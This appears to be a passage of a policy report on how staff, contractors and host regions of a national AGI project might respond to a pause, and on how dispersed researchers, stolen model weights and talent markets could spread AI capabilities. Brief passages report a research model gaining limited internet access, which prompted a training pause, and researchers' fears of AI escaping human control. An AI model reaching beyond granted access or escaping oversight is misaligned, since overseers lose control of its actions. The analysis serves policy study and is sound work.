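Host regions might care less about an AGI project than they did about Apollo or the weapons laboratories. A large data center can employ thousands of builders for a year or two but needs far fewer people to run it, so a region's stake could fall just as the project became established, unless the government kept building there. Placing the project at an existing weapons laboratory would change this, because local politicians have long defended Los Alamos and Livermore.

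Contractors would probably have the most money at stake. A company that had borrowed to build data centers for the project would still have to repay the loans during a halt. Whether it resisted would depend largely on whether the halt still let it rent those computers to commercial customers.

The staff's position also depends on how widely the restraint applies. If the government paused only its own project, many researchers could move to private AI companies. A treaty that stopped frontier AI everywhere would eliminate those jobs at the same time. Ordinary staff would therefore have the strongest financial reason to oppose the restraint that would slow AI the most.

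The argument is most convincing on technical advice, and there it applies mainly to directors. The directors of the weapons laboratories told President Carter that the arsenal needed testing, and few outsiders could contradict them. AI may be even harder for outsiders to judge. Rendall and colleagues point out that, unlike planes or missiles, it "escapes easy counting", and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong.

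Advice about a rival's intentions would be especially important. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the United States and China face a trust dilemma over superintelligence, not a prisoner's dilemma. Each prefers restraint as long as it believes the other will hold back too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each does better by racing whatever the other does. If they are right, a director who honestly overestimates China's determination to race could cause a race that neither government wanted. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

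Carter could at least hear from Norris Bradbury and Carson Mark, retired weapons scientists whose knowledge was still relevant because warheads change slowly. An AI researcher who left a secret project two years earlier might know little about its current models, so the government would need independent experts with continuing access. RAND has proposed something similar, according to *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic. Under RAND's plan, the United States would develop regulatory expertise, tools for understanding advanced AI at home and abroad, and technology to verify agreements. These would be much more useful if they existed before anyone proposed a pause.

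Resistance to the pause itself would depend on its length and on what the staff did in the meantime. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the possibility of a "verification megaproject" to check that every country complied with a halt. Some of the staff could work on that, or on making AI safer. Like the Stockpile Stewardship Program, such work would soften opposition but keep together a team that could quickly start building again.

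### The OpenAI letter of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within three days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate him and resign. They threatened to join Microsoft, which had promised jobs to all of them. Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed. Altman returned within five days, under a mostly new board.

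The employees had a clear financial motive. Investors were preparing to buy some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. But nearly all the employees shared this motive, so we can't tell from it which of them acted on it. The board had also explained itself badly, and many employees admired Altman. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed him, said on the *TED AI Show* podcast in 2024 that staff had heard the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned immediately, and that people were afraid to oppose him. Toner was defending her own decision, but such pressure would help explain why so many people signed so quickly.

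The board had not ordered a pause in AI development, so this was not a direct test of resistance to restraint. It came close in one respect, because the signers complained that the board had told managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". OpenAI's nonprofit board existed partly so that it could put safety ahead of the company's interests, and the staff showed that the board could not use that authority without their support.

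OpenAI's employees had power because they had an unusually good alternative. Microsoft already had access to much of OpenAI's technology and could supply the computers, so their threat to rebuild the company there was believable. Staff on a secret national project could not take their work to another employer. American law also forbids federal employees to strike, and President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 air traffic controllers for doing so in 1981. Contractors' employees have more freedom, but threatening to stop work or resign en masse would give them little leverage over a government that wanted to end the project.

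### Warnings and resignations

AI company staff have also acted in favor of restraint, though few did so before 2026. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI's dangers without retaliation. Several signed anonymously. Signing could harm a career, whereas with the November 2023 letter it had been harder to refuse, so the difference in signature totals is weak evidence of what most staff believed.

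Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone. He told Axios that he had worked there for four months and that his shares would have started to vest after six (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). Leaving therefore cost him money, which is good evidence that he believed the warning. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so industry-wide restraint could cost him money too.

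Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would lead it to skip steps. He also said that what sometimes seemed like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people justify pushing ahead. On a national project, fear of China might do even more to persuade conscientious people that stopping would be irresponsible.

By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). He called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. If the people who advise leaders about a model's risks leave when they are worried, their successors may worry less.

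This happened on a larger scale at Los Alamos after 1945. Resignations are therefore a poor guide to how the remaining staff will behave. They show that some people put belief before money, but they may also make the organization more willing to continue.

Some researchers agree with a warning but stay in their jobs. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger stayed. A researcher can think the work is extremely dangerous and still believe that being there makes it safer. Such a researcher might support a pause that covered every company but see little point in one that stopped only their own.

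A departing employee can also get the public's attention. Coxon's posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). On a classified project, he could have risked prosecution for supporting a warning with details. Secrecy would also hamper staff who wanted to campaign against a pause, but directors could still argue against one in private meetings.

### Unsafe to release, or unsafe to build?

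Mills (2026), a further Axios report published in *Scoop* in November, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Many employees no longer believed that their companies' strongest models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others thought the companies should stop training new models altogether. Several feared that executives would choose profits over safety. The sources were anonymous, and alarmed people may be more likely to talk to a reporter, so we can't tell from the article what share of the staff held each view.

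Opposing a model's release threatens a researcher's job much less than opposing its development. The companies were discussing whether to keep their best models for internal use and sell the products those models helped to make. Researchers could then keep building stronger models and still be paid. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

A national AGI project would probably keep its models secret from the start, so staff who mainly objected to public release might be comfortable there. The employees who wanted to stop training are better evidence that staff could demand restraint from a government, but nobody has published a count of them.

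Executives have called for limits too. The same article reports that Altman praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written about pacing the frontier. Most weapons laboratory directors, by contrast, argued against limits. But a limit on the whole industry would also restrain a company's competitors, and an executive risks little by supporting one before a government proposes it.

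OpenAI has paused some of its own work. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company would pause some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a broader pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in the training and evaluation of its most capable models. That pause came after a research model gained limited internet access. No staff revolt like the one in 2023 followed either pause.

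These pauses show that an AI company can stop important work for a short time when its managers want to. The staff kept their jobs and could expect to resume within weeks, so they had little reason to resist. A national project would have at least as much freedom to pause, since it would not need sales, though it might face more pressure from the military. Neither pause shows how staff would react to a five-year halt.

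All these people worked for private firms, so they are an uncertain guide to how a national project's staff would behave. Many held shares and stood to gain from growth, which public employees would not. They could also move to a competitor or speak to reporters, while a national project might recruit people who accepted secrecy and saw AI as a contest with China. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The weapons laboratories are also an uncertain guide, because their staff mostly built versions of a weapon that already existed. AGI researchers would be building something that some of them expect to escape human control, which gives those researchers a personal reason to want it stopped.

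### Fewer researchers and more computers

AI may also reduce the number of people whose jobs depend on the project. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents completed research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users. A company could dismiss researchers, or keep them all and attempt more research, so these figures do not predict how many jobs will remain.

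They do suggest that more of the money will go to computing. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 240 working days, that comes to

$$240 \times 2{,}400 = 576{,}000 \text{ dollars a year}.$$

OpenAI's actual cost is presumably lower than its list prices. Even so, the constituency for a project that spent money this way would be chip makers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers more than scientists, so generous severance for the staff would remove only a small part of the opposition to ending it.

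A smaller staff would also have less power to restrain the project. Leaders who depend on thousands of researchers have to keep most of them willing to work. If a few dozen people and many AI agents could do the same research, leaders could replace anyone who objected. This supports Forethought's concern about concentrated power and makes it less likely that conscientious staff would stop a reckless government.

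### Telling livelihood from conviction

If staff resisted restraint, the government would want to know why, because money can address a fear of unemployment but not a belief that China will win.

| What to observe | If livelihood matters most | If conviction matters most |
|---|---|---|
| The government guarantees pay during a halt | Opposition falls sharply | Opposition barely changes |
| A rival verifiably stops | Staff find new reasons to continue | Those who feared the rival accept a halt |
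| Tests reveal a serious danger | Staff propose safeguards that keep the work going | More staff ask to stop |
| People retire or take secure jobs elsewhere | Their views soften | They keep the same views |

None of these observations would be conclusive alone. Someone who loves the work may oppose a halt even on full pay, and a retired researcher may change their mind because of new evidence. Long careers can also shape sincere beliefs, as Hugh Gusterson found at Livermore. The pattern across many people would be more informative than any one person's explanation.

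A government could learn something before a dispute began by running an anonymous survey. It could ask 1,000 staff whether they would support a two-year halt, and tell a randomly chosen half that their pay would continue. If opinion was evenly divided, the margin of error for the difference between the two groups would be about

$$2\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{500} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{500}} \approx 6 \text{ percentage points}.$$

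A gap much larger than that would be good evidence that livelihood influences what staff say about a halt. Staff might still behave differently in a real halt, particularly if they doubted the government would keep paying them. The directors would need separate study, because there would be too few of them for such a survey and their advice would probably matter more.

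## Could dispersed AI researchers spread dangerous capabilities?

Dispersed AI researchers could spread dangerous capabilities, but mainly to companies and governments that already have large computers and competent staff. A newly hired researcher might save them months of work but could do little for a group without those resources. The greater danger is probably that someone takes a trained model, because running one requires far less computing power and expertise than creating one.

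### What a researcher can take

| Part | How it moves | What the receiver still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas and training methods | In memory or conversation; many are already public | Chips, data and a team to make them work |
| Knowledge of what failed | In memory | A program advanced enough to face the same choices |
| Engineering skill | With the person, and best with a team | Large computers to use it on |
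| Code | As copied files | Similar hardware, and people who understand the code |
| Model weights | As a very large file | Chips to run the model, but no new training run |

Ideas are the easiest thing for researchers to take with them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that some secrets worth $100 million were only a few lines of code. He was asking for government help against espionage, so he had a reason to choose a striking figure, but a short formula or a well-chosen setting can improve a whole training run.

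Knowing what failed can be just as useful, because a failed AI experiment ties up chips as well as taking time. Engineering skill is harder to pass on, since much of it is tacit knowledge of how to keep thousands of chips working together for weeks. Code can be copied in seconds, but programmers write it for their own company's computers and soon replace it.

Weights are different because they are the finished product. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published the weights of a model called V3 in December 2024. They consist of 671 billion numbers, most of them stored in one byte each, so the file takes up roughly

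$$671 \text{ billion} \times 1 \text{ byte} = 671 \text{ gigabytes}.$$

DeepSeek's model fits on a pocket-sized drive. The company trained it on 2,048 chips for about two months, but a single server with eight high-memory chips can run it. A thief could therefore run a similar secret model with less than 1 percent as many chips as its developer used to train it, although serving many users at once would take more.

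Companies guard model weights more closely than ideas. In May 2025 Anthropic began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, so that a theft would take long enough for someone to notice. This doesn't prevent researchers from leaving with what they remember.

### The chain from knowledge to use

The four conditions for a weapons scientist to become a proliferation risk also apply to AI researchers, but the conditions least likely to be met are different for the two groups.

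| Condition | Nuclear weapons after 1991 | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Useful knowledge | Stays useful for decades | Much of it goes out of date within a year or two |
| Willingness | Usually meant helping a foreign weapons program | May only mean accepting another job |
| A buyer within reach | A few governments, recruiting in secret | Many rich companies, recruiting openly |
| Ability to use it | Needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Needs advanced chips, power and staff |

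Contact with a buyer, which isolation made difficult for many Soviet scientists, is hardly an obstacle in AI. Suppose that one in ten of the 5,000 technical staff at the top companies would work for a foreign competitor, that all of these could find one, and that half of the competitors could use what they know. Then

$$5{,}000 \times \tfrac{1}{10} \times 1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 250.$$

This example uses the same invented fractions for willingness and use as the earlier one, in which 2,000 bomb designers made ten successful sales. But each of the 250 would probably matter much less than a bomb designer, because their new employers could get most of the same knowledge elsewhere.

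The need for chips is a weaker barrier than the need for nuclear material. Governments tightly control plutonium, whereas companies sell advanced chips in large numbers and rent them out by the hour. American export controls make it harder for Chinese companies to buy the best chips, but do not stop them from training strong models.

A shortage of chips can also make a researcher more valuable. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level had been halving about every eight months, thanks to better methods. A newcomer who brought a full year of such improvements would make a laboratory's chips go

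$$2^{12/8} \approx 2.8$$

times as far. That is an upper limit, since no researcher knows all of a year's advances and many of them are public anyway. The estimate is also uncertain. With the five to fourteen months that Ho and colleagues considered plausible, the multiplier ranges from about 1.8 to 5.3.

### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

The best-documented theft of AI secrets involved hardware and software for training models, not the models themselves. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Google software engineer Linwei Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding founded an AI company in China and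 told investors he could build such a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned in December 2023.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August, ruling that prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood. On 1 September he received a sentence of one year minus a day, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing.

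China probably did not gain much from Ding's theft. His lawyer told the jury that he had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). A defense lawyer has an interest in saying this, but the judge's ruling also described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Even if the theft had been well organized, using the documents would have required a factory able to make the chips.

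The case also shows how poorly espionage law fits AI. Bomb designs have few buyers other than states, but a private company may be the natural buyer for AI secrets. A Chinese company does not count as the Chinese government under that law, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains. In October 2026, the State Department used a different law to sanction Ding's company and four entities tied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor. The sanctions bar Americans from buying significant stakes in any of the five, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

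### Disputes between American companies

Knowledge also moves between American AI companies, and courts have done little to stop people from taking what they remember to a new employer. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to obtain source code and other secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the suit in February 2026. She wrote that it described eight people leaving for OpenAI at about the same time, but no misconduct by OpenAI (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026)).

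The second version concerned a presentation that Xuechen Li, a former xAI engineer, gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed it for good in June. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), she reasoned that employers routinely ask candidates about past work, and that a court can't infer from such questions that an employer wants secrets. OpenAI says Li never worked there.

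xAI is also suing Li himself. It alleges that he quit three days after selling about $7 million of company shares and later admitted in writing that he had taken secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). Li has denied wrongdoing, and the case was still open in June 2026.

A criminal case at OpenAI suggests that conversations can be a target too. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes a recorder that staff found on 30 September, plugged into the back of a television in a conference room where executives often discussed unpublished research and technical progress. Prosecutors charged one of the company's engineers with hiding it, and no court has yet decided whether he did. Tucker's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing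 recording device* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen no sign that he took weights, source code or customer data. The complaint does not give a motive.

Ding, Li and the OpenAI engineer all had jobs at leading companies at the time of the acts that prosecutors or their employers accused them of. These are only the cases that companies noticed, and there has been no mass layoff of frontier AI researchers to test whether losing their jobs would lead them to sell what they know. But the cases show that keeping people employed is not enough to protect secrets, and it may leave them with access to more.

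### From TSMC to SMIC

The chip industry has a longer record of experts taking know-how to rivals. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, and SMIC is its main competitor in mainland China. In 2003, TSMC sued SMIC, accusing it of hiring more than 100 TSMC employees and asking some of them to bring trade secrets. In 2005, SMIC agreed to pay $175 million. TSMC later sued again, and after a jury found against SMIC, the company agreed in 2009 to pay another $200 million and hand over shares.

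This hiring did not close the gap. SMIC was still several years behind in 2017, when it made Liang Mong-song its joint chief executive. Liang had been a senior research director at TSMC and then worked for Samsung, until a Taiwanese court barred him from working there through the end of 2015. SMIC began mass production of 14-nanometre chips in 2019, and by 2022 analysts had found 7-nanometre chips it had made, about four years after TSMC reached that stage.

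Liang submitted a resignation letter in December 2020 but did not follow through. In it, he wrote that he and more than 2,000 engineers had developed five generations of technology in three years, work that would normally take ten or more. He was in a dispute with his board and had good reason to praise himself. But SMIC did advance unusually quickly under him, and his experience at two leading chipmakers probably helped.

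When Liang joined SMIC, it already had factories, foreign machines and thousands of engineers. It still could not get the most advanced machines for printing chips, because the Dutch government did not let their maker send them to China, so SMIC had to use older ones in a slower and more expensive way. An AI researcher who joined a laboratory short of chips could likewise help it get more out of its equipment but could not make up for the chips it lacked.

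The United States later restricted people as well as machines. In October 2022 it began requiring its citizens and permanent residents to get a license before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, and equipment companies withdrew American staff within days. A government could write a similar rule for former staff of a national AGI project, although it would be harder to enforce against someone who gives advice over the internet.

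### Traffic between the United States and China

Chinese companies have openly hired researchers from American ones. In 2025, ByteDance put Wu Yonghui, formerly of Google, in charge of its AI research, and Tencent hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI. Such moves are usually legal, and nobody has shown that either man took secrets.

But China does not depend on researchers who have studied or worked abroad. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution examined about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had spent some time at an American institution. Most Chinese researchers in the United States seem to stay. The Carnegie Endowment traced 100 leading ones who worked there in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025.

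China also fears losing people. On 15 September 2026 it introduced rules that allow exit bans on citizens who might endanger its "industrial or technological security", according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek already needed permission to travel. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that by late September the authorities had told some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children needed permission too, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

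The Taiwanese journalist 吳 (2026) points out in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* that China already used this system for nuclear scientists and managers of state firms, and that these limits extend it to private companies. The limits require prior approval to leave the country but don't ban leaving completely. They may backfire, since ambitious young researchers who expect such limits could leave before they become important enough to need permission.

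### How long a secret lasts

A researcher's knowledge helps a rival most when the rival would otherwise need years to discover it, but recent leads in AI have been much shorter. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best models with published weights trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023.

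One important AI training method spread in four months. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, but did not explain in detail how it had trained the model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model and its training method, and within days another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, described a similar approach.

DeepSeek's work was not purely independent. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. The White House has since accused China of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web. Where distillation works, a rival can copy some of a model's abilities without hiring the people who built it.

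Suppose a researcher leaves with 20 useful methods that nobody outside knows, and that outsiders discover half of the remaining ones every six months. After 18 months the researcher has

$$20 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{18/6} = 2.5$$

secrets left on average. On these invented numbers, keeping former staff away from rivals for a year and a half would prevent most of the loss.

A national AGI project could have a longer lead, though. Epoch's estimates compare models that companies have released, and a secret project would release nothing. Rivals learned from o1 that long reasoning was worth pursuing before they knew how OpenAI had done it. They would get no such hints from a secret project's releases, but a former researcher could give them one in a sentence.

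A worldwide halt would make the problem worse. The 20 secrets lose value only because other people keep doing research. If a treaty stopped most of that research, the methods would stay secret longer, and a government that wanted to cheat would have more reason to hire the people who knew them. Dispersed researchers may therefore pose little risk when one country stops alone, because its rivals soon catch up anyway, but more when every country is supposed to stop.

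### When the model is the expert

Capable AI models reduce the need for some human experts. A company that wants to reproduce a published training method can ask a model to explain it, write the code and look for mistakes. This makes an ordinary engineer from a project that has closed less valuable to a foreign buyer. People with unpublished knowledge, or the judgment to choose which experiments to run on scarce chips, remain valuable.

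The same development makes stolen weights more valuable. A weapons designer can advise only one program at a time, but a thief can run as many copies of a model as the available chips allow and use them to help develop the next model. If the project trained its model on its own code and research notes, the weights might also contain some of the methods that departing staff would know.

Stolen weights would not entirely replace a team. OpenAI's agents, for example, usually failed to write the code that serves models to users, which a thief would need to run a large model efficiently. Buyers would therefore still want a few experienced engineers, and the most dangerous combination is a copy of the weights and someone who has run them. The stolen model would fall behind newer ones, but it could remain dangerous for years if it could help design biological weapons, for instance.

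The order of events in a closure therefore matters. Most of South Africa's bomb builders left only after the bombs were gone. A government closing an AGI project could similarly secure or destroy every copy of the weights and restrict access to the code before it announced any layoffs. Ding downloaded his files in his last two weeks at Google, when he knew he was leaving but still had access.

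## Do private-sector jobs make the problem of unemployed AI experts smaller or larger?

Private-sector jobs make it less likely that AI experts will become desperate and sell what they know to a hostile state. But if a government wants to slow AI down, companies can undermine that goal by hiring the people it lets go and continuing the work. Which effect is stronger depends mainly on how much of the industry has to stop.

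### Pay and movement between companies

AI pay was high well before the recent bidding war. DeepMind's staff cost about $345,000 each when Google bought the AI company in 2014, and by about 2023 pay packages for top software engineers had passed $700,000, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*.

In the summer of 2025 Meta began offering researchers far more to join a new superintelligence laboratory. The largest signing bonuses were reportedly $100 million. According to Huxiu's *AI人才天价薪酬背后* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, an Anthropic co-founder confirmed the offers and called them cheap compared with the value such people create, while a Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus. Meta hired at least 16 scientists and engineers from rivals and other technology companies, 10 of them from OpenAI, according to *Meta Lures Talent With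 Sky-High Pay*. Part of their pay was in shares that could take more than four years to become fully theirs, so people who left early might lose some.

OpenAI responded with larger stock awards and let new staff own them sooner. Its stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee, about six times what Google paid before it went public, adjusted for inflation (Fortune, 2026). A few very large awards probably raise that average, and the shares will hold their value only if investors stay optimistic. Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, reports that staff costs took about 46 percent of OpenAI's revenue, compared with 15 percent at Google and 6 percent at Facebook in the year before each went public.

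Chinese companies are also bidding against each other for AI specialists. The best-paid earn up to 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) a year, and more than 100 senior engineers and executives left the leading internet companies within twelve months, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). Nearly 70 of them left Seed, ByteDance's AI research unit, and about 30 of those went to Tencent.

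Movement between American companies is also heavy, but some of the figures are easy to misread. By one count that Huxiu cites, Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. The same count puts the median time that Anthropic's researchers have been there at only 0.8 years, which sounds as if people leave quickly. But Anthropic's research staff had grown by about 150 percent. If that growth took place within a year, the share of researchers who joined during the year was at least

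$$\frac{150}{100 + 150} = 60\%,$$

so the median would be below one year even if nobody had left.

### Rules on changing jobs

American law does little to slow these moves. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based, refuses to enforce almost all non-compete clauses, which forbid employees from joining a competitor after they leave. Many other states do enforce them. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban them nationwide in 2024, but a federal court in Texas struck down the ban before it took effect, and the commission dropped its appeal in September 2025.

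Chinese law allows non-competes of up to two years for senior staff and people who know trade secrets, as long as the employer pays them compensation during that time. English courts enforce reasonable non-competes. In April 2025, Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was using non-competes of up to a year for some staff in Britain and paying them in the meantime, an arrangement known there as garden leave.

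A government closing a national AGI project could therefore copy existing examples, but in California it would need a new federal law or contracts that the state's courts would accept.

### Why good jobs might help

An AI researcher with several job offers is under much less financial pressure than a Soviet physicist waiting five months for wages. Danilenko contacted the Iranian embassy after his diamond business left him short of money. An AI researcher who lost a government job could earn more at a company within weeks, and would therefore have little reason to accept the legal risk of secretly helping a foreign military.

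Good private-sector jobs also give researchers less reason to lobby against closing the state project, since they lose little if they can do similar work for more money elsewhere. This applies less to directors and contractors.

High pay doesn't remove every motive for selling secrets, though. Linwei Ding had a job at Google when he copied its files. A foreign government that wanted a few particular people could also match even Meta's offers, so protection depends partly on the law and on people's unwillingness to help that government.

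### Why they might make things worse

The companies that hire these people want what they know. Chinese researchers call this knowledge a "recipe": the size of the model, the mix of data, the training method and the tricks that make it work. *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes how recipes move between companies along with the staff. Zhou Chang, who had worked at Alibaba on training models to handle images as well as text, joined ByteDance in 2024. According to the article, his arrival quickly produced a breakthrough and laid the basis for Seedance, ByteDance's popular video model. Some candidates also reveal their team's methods during job interviews.

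Zhou probably helped, but ByteDance also had a large staff and many chips, so the article may give one person too much credit. Even so, the case shows how quickly a company can use a new researcher's experience when it already has the staff and chips.

A government would struggle to outbid these companies. Most federal salaries are capped just below $200,000 a year. A national project could pay more through contractors, as the weapons laboratories do, but it could not offer shares that might multiply in value. The people with the best offers would probably leave first, perhaps as soon as they heard a closure was likely.

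Huxiu attributes the very high salaries to a "bottleneck premium". A failed training run can waste tens of millions of yuan, so companies pay to hire people who can prevent such failures and to keep them from joining rivals. On this view, the premium comes from a researcher's position in the race rather than from the researcher personally, and it would shrink if the race ended or companies ran short of cash. The private-sector jobs that protect researchers from hardship therefore depend on frontier AI development continuing somewhere.

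### How much of the industry stops

| What stops | Legal frontier jobs left | Main danger from dispersal |
|---|---|---|
| The state project only | At home and abroad | Companies carry on the work with the project's former staff |
| All frontier development in one country | Abroad | Researchers move abroad, or advise foreign companies from home |
| Frontier development everywhere | None | A secret project hires people whose skills have lost their legal market |

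#### Only the state project stops

Staff have the best outside options when a government closes its own project and leaves the companies alone. Almost nobody would have to leave the field, whereas about half of the Super Collider's physicists left physics. If the project had 2,000 technical staff and the top companies hired them all, those companies' technical workforce of about 5,000 would grow by 40 percent. Progress would probably speed up by less than 40 percent, since researchers also need chips, but the companies might be able to rent the project's chips too.

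If the government ended the project to slow the development of dangerous AI, the experts' move to private companies would defeat much of the purpose. But the closure could still succeed if the government wanted to save money or feared what a future president might do with a secret superintelligence.

#### One country stops

A ban on all frontier development in the United States would remove the easiest jobs to move to. To continue frontier work, researchers would have to emigrate, transfer to a foreign office of the same company, or work remotely for a foreign employer. Many have families and homes that would keep them where they are. Others come from abroad and might be glad to return.

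Several countries have good jobs for AI researchers. In Israel, they can earn up to 90,000 shekels a month plus stock options, according to Globes' *AI researchers command lavish salaries* (2026). But few countries could employ many frontier researchers. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* finds that the United States and China are moving further ahead of other countries in training and recruiting leading AI researchers, although the rest of Asia is gaining ground and Europe is slipping. An American ban would thus make China the strongest alternative employer, the outcome Washington would least want.

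The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for a worldwide halt, expects a national halt to achieve little. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimates that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. Emigration could shorten that time, but the lead is so small that this would make little difference to the result.

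Some AI company staff also prefer joint action. Fortune (2026) reported in July on a letter in which employees of leading laboratories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. These employees asked for restraint even though they had well-paid jobs. They may have known that a company or country that stops alone can lose its best people to those that continue.

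#### Everyone stops

An international halt would close every legal frontier laboratory at about the same time. This would be the closest parallel to 1992, when few lawful employers wanted the skills of thousands of specialists whom some governments were eager to recruit. The bottleneck premium would disappear, and shares in AI companies would probably lose much of their value.

The researchers would still be much better off than the Soviet scientists were. Many have savings, and they could write ordinary software. The draft treaty would also permit running existing models and developing AI for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. A fall in pay from $1.5 million to $300,000 would be painful, but nobody would go hungry. The people most likely to accept a secret offer might be those who miss the work or think the halt is a mistake.

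*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, an August 2026 post, presents a darker view from antra, a contributor to the AI research group Anima Labs. In antra's opinion, any serious threat of regulation would raise the black-market price of AI research and make the work "scatter instantly", and no ban on training new AI would last more than three or four years. These are guesses from a casual online conversation. Part of the reasoning is sound, since a secret laboratory gains more when nobody else is advancing and can afford to pay more for staff. But it would also have to hide its chips. The draft treaty would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A group with fewer chips could still look for better training methods, so the draft restricts research as well as hardware.

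### What it would cost to keep 2,000 researchers

Suppose a government wants to keep 2,000 frontier researchers in harmless work for a year. The calculation below compares three levels of pay with the full cost of an ISTC participant in the late 1990s.

For a frontier laboratory's spending, take Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent. Its adjusted costs were therefore about

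$$\frac{16.8 \text{ billion} \times (1 - 0.11)}{92 \text{ days}} \approx 163 \text{ million dollars a day}.$$

Adjusted figures usually leave out stock pay, so the true cost was probably higher.

| Yearly cost per person | Where the figure comes from | Cost for 2,000 people | Equivalent time at Anthropic's rate of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,660 | ISTC participant, late 1990s | $7.3 million | About an hour |
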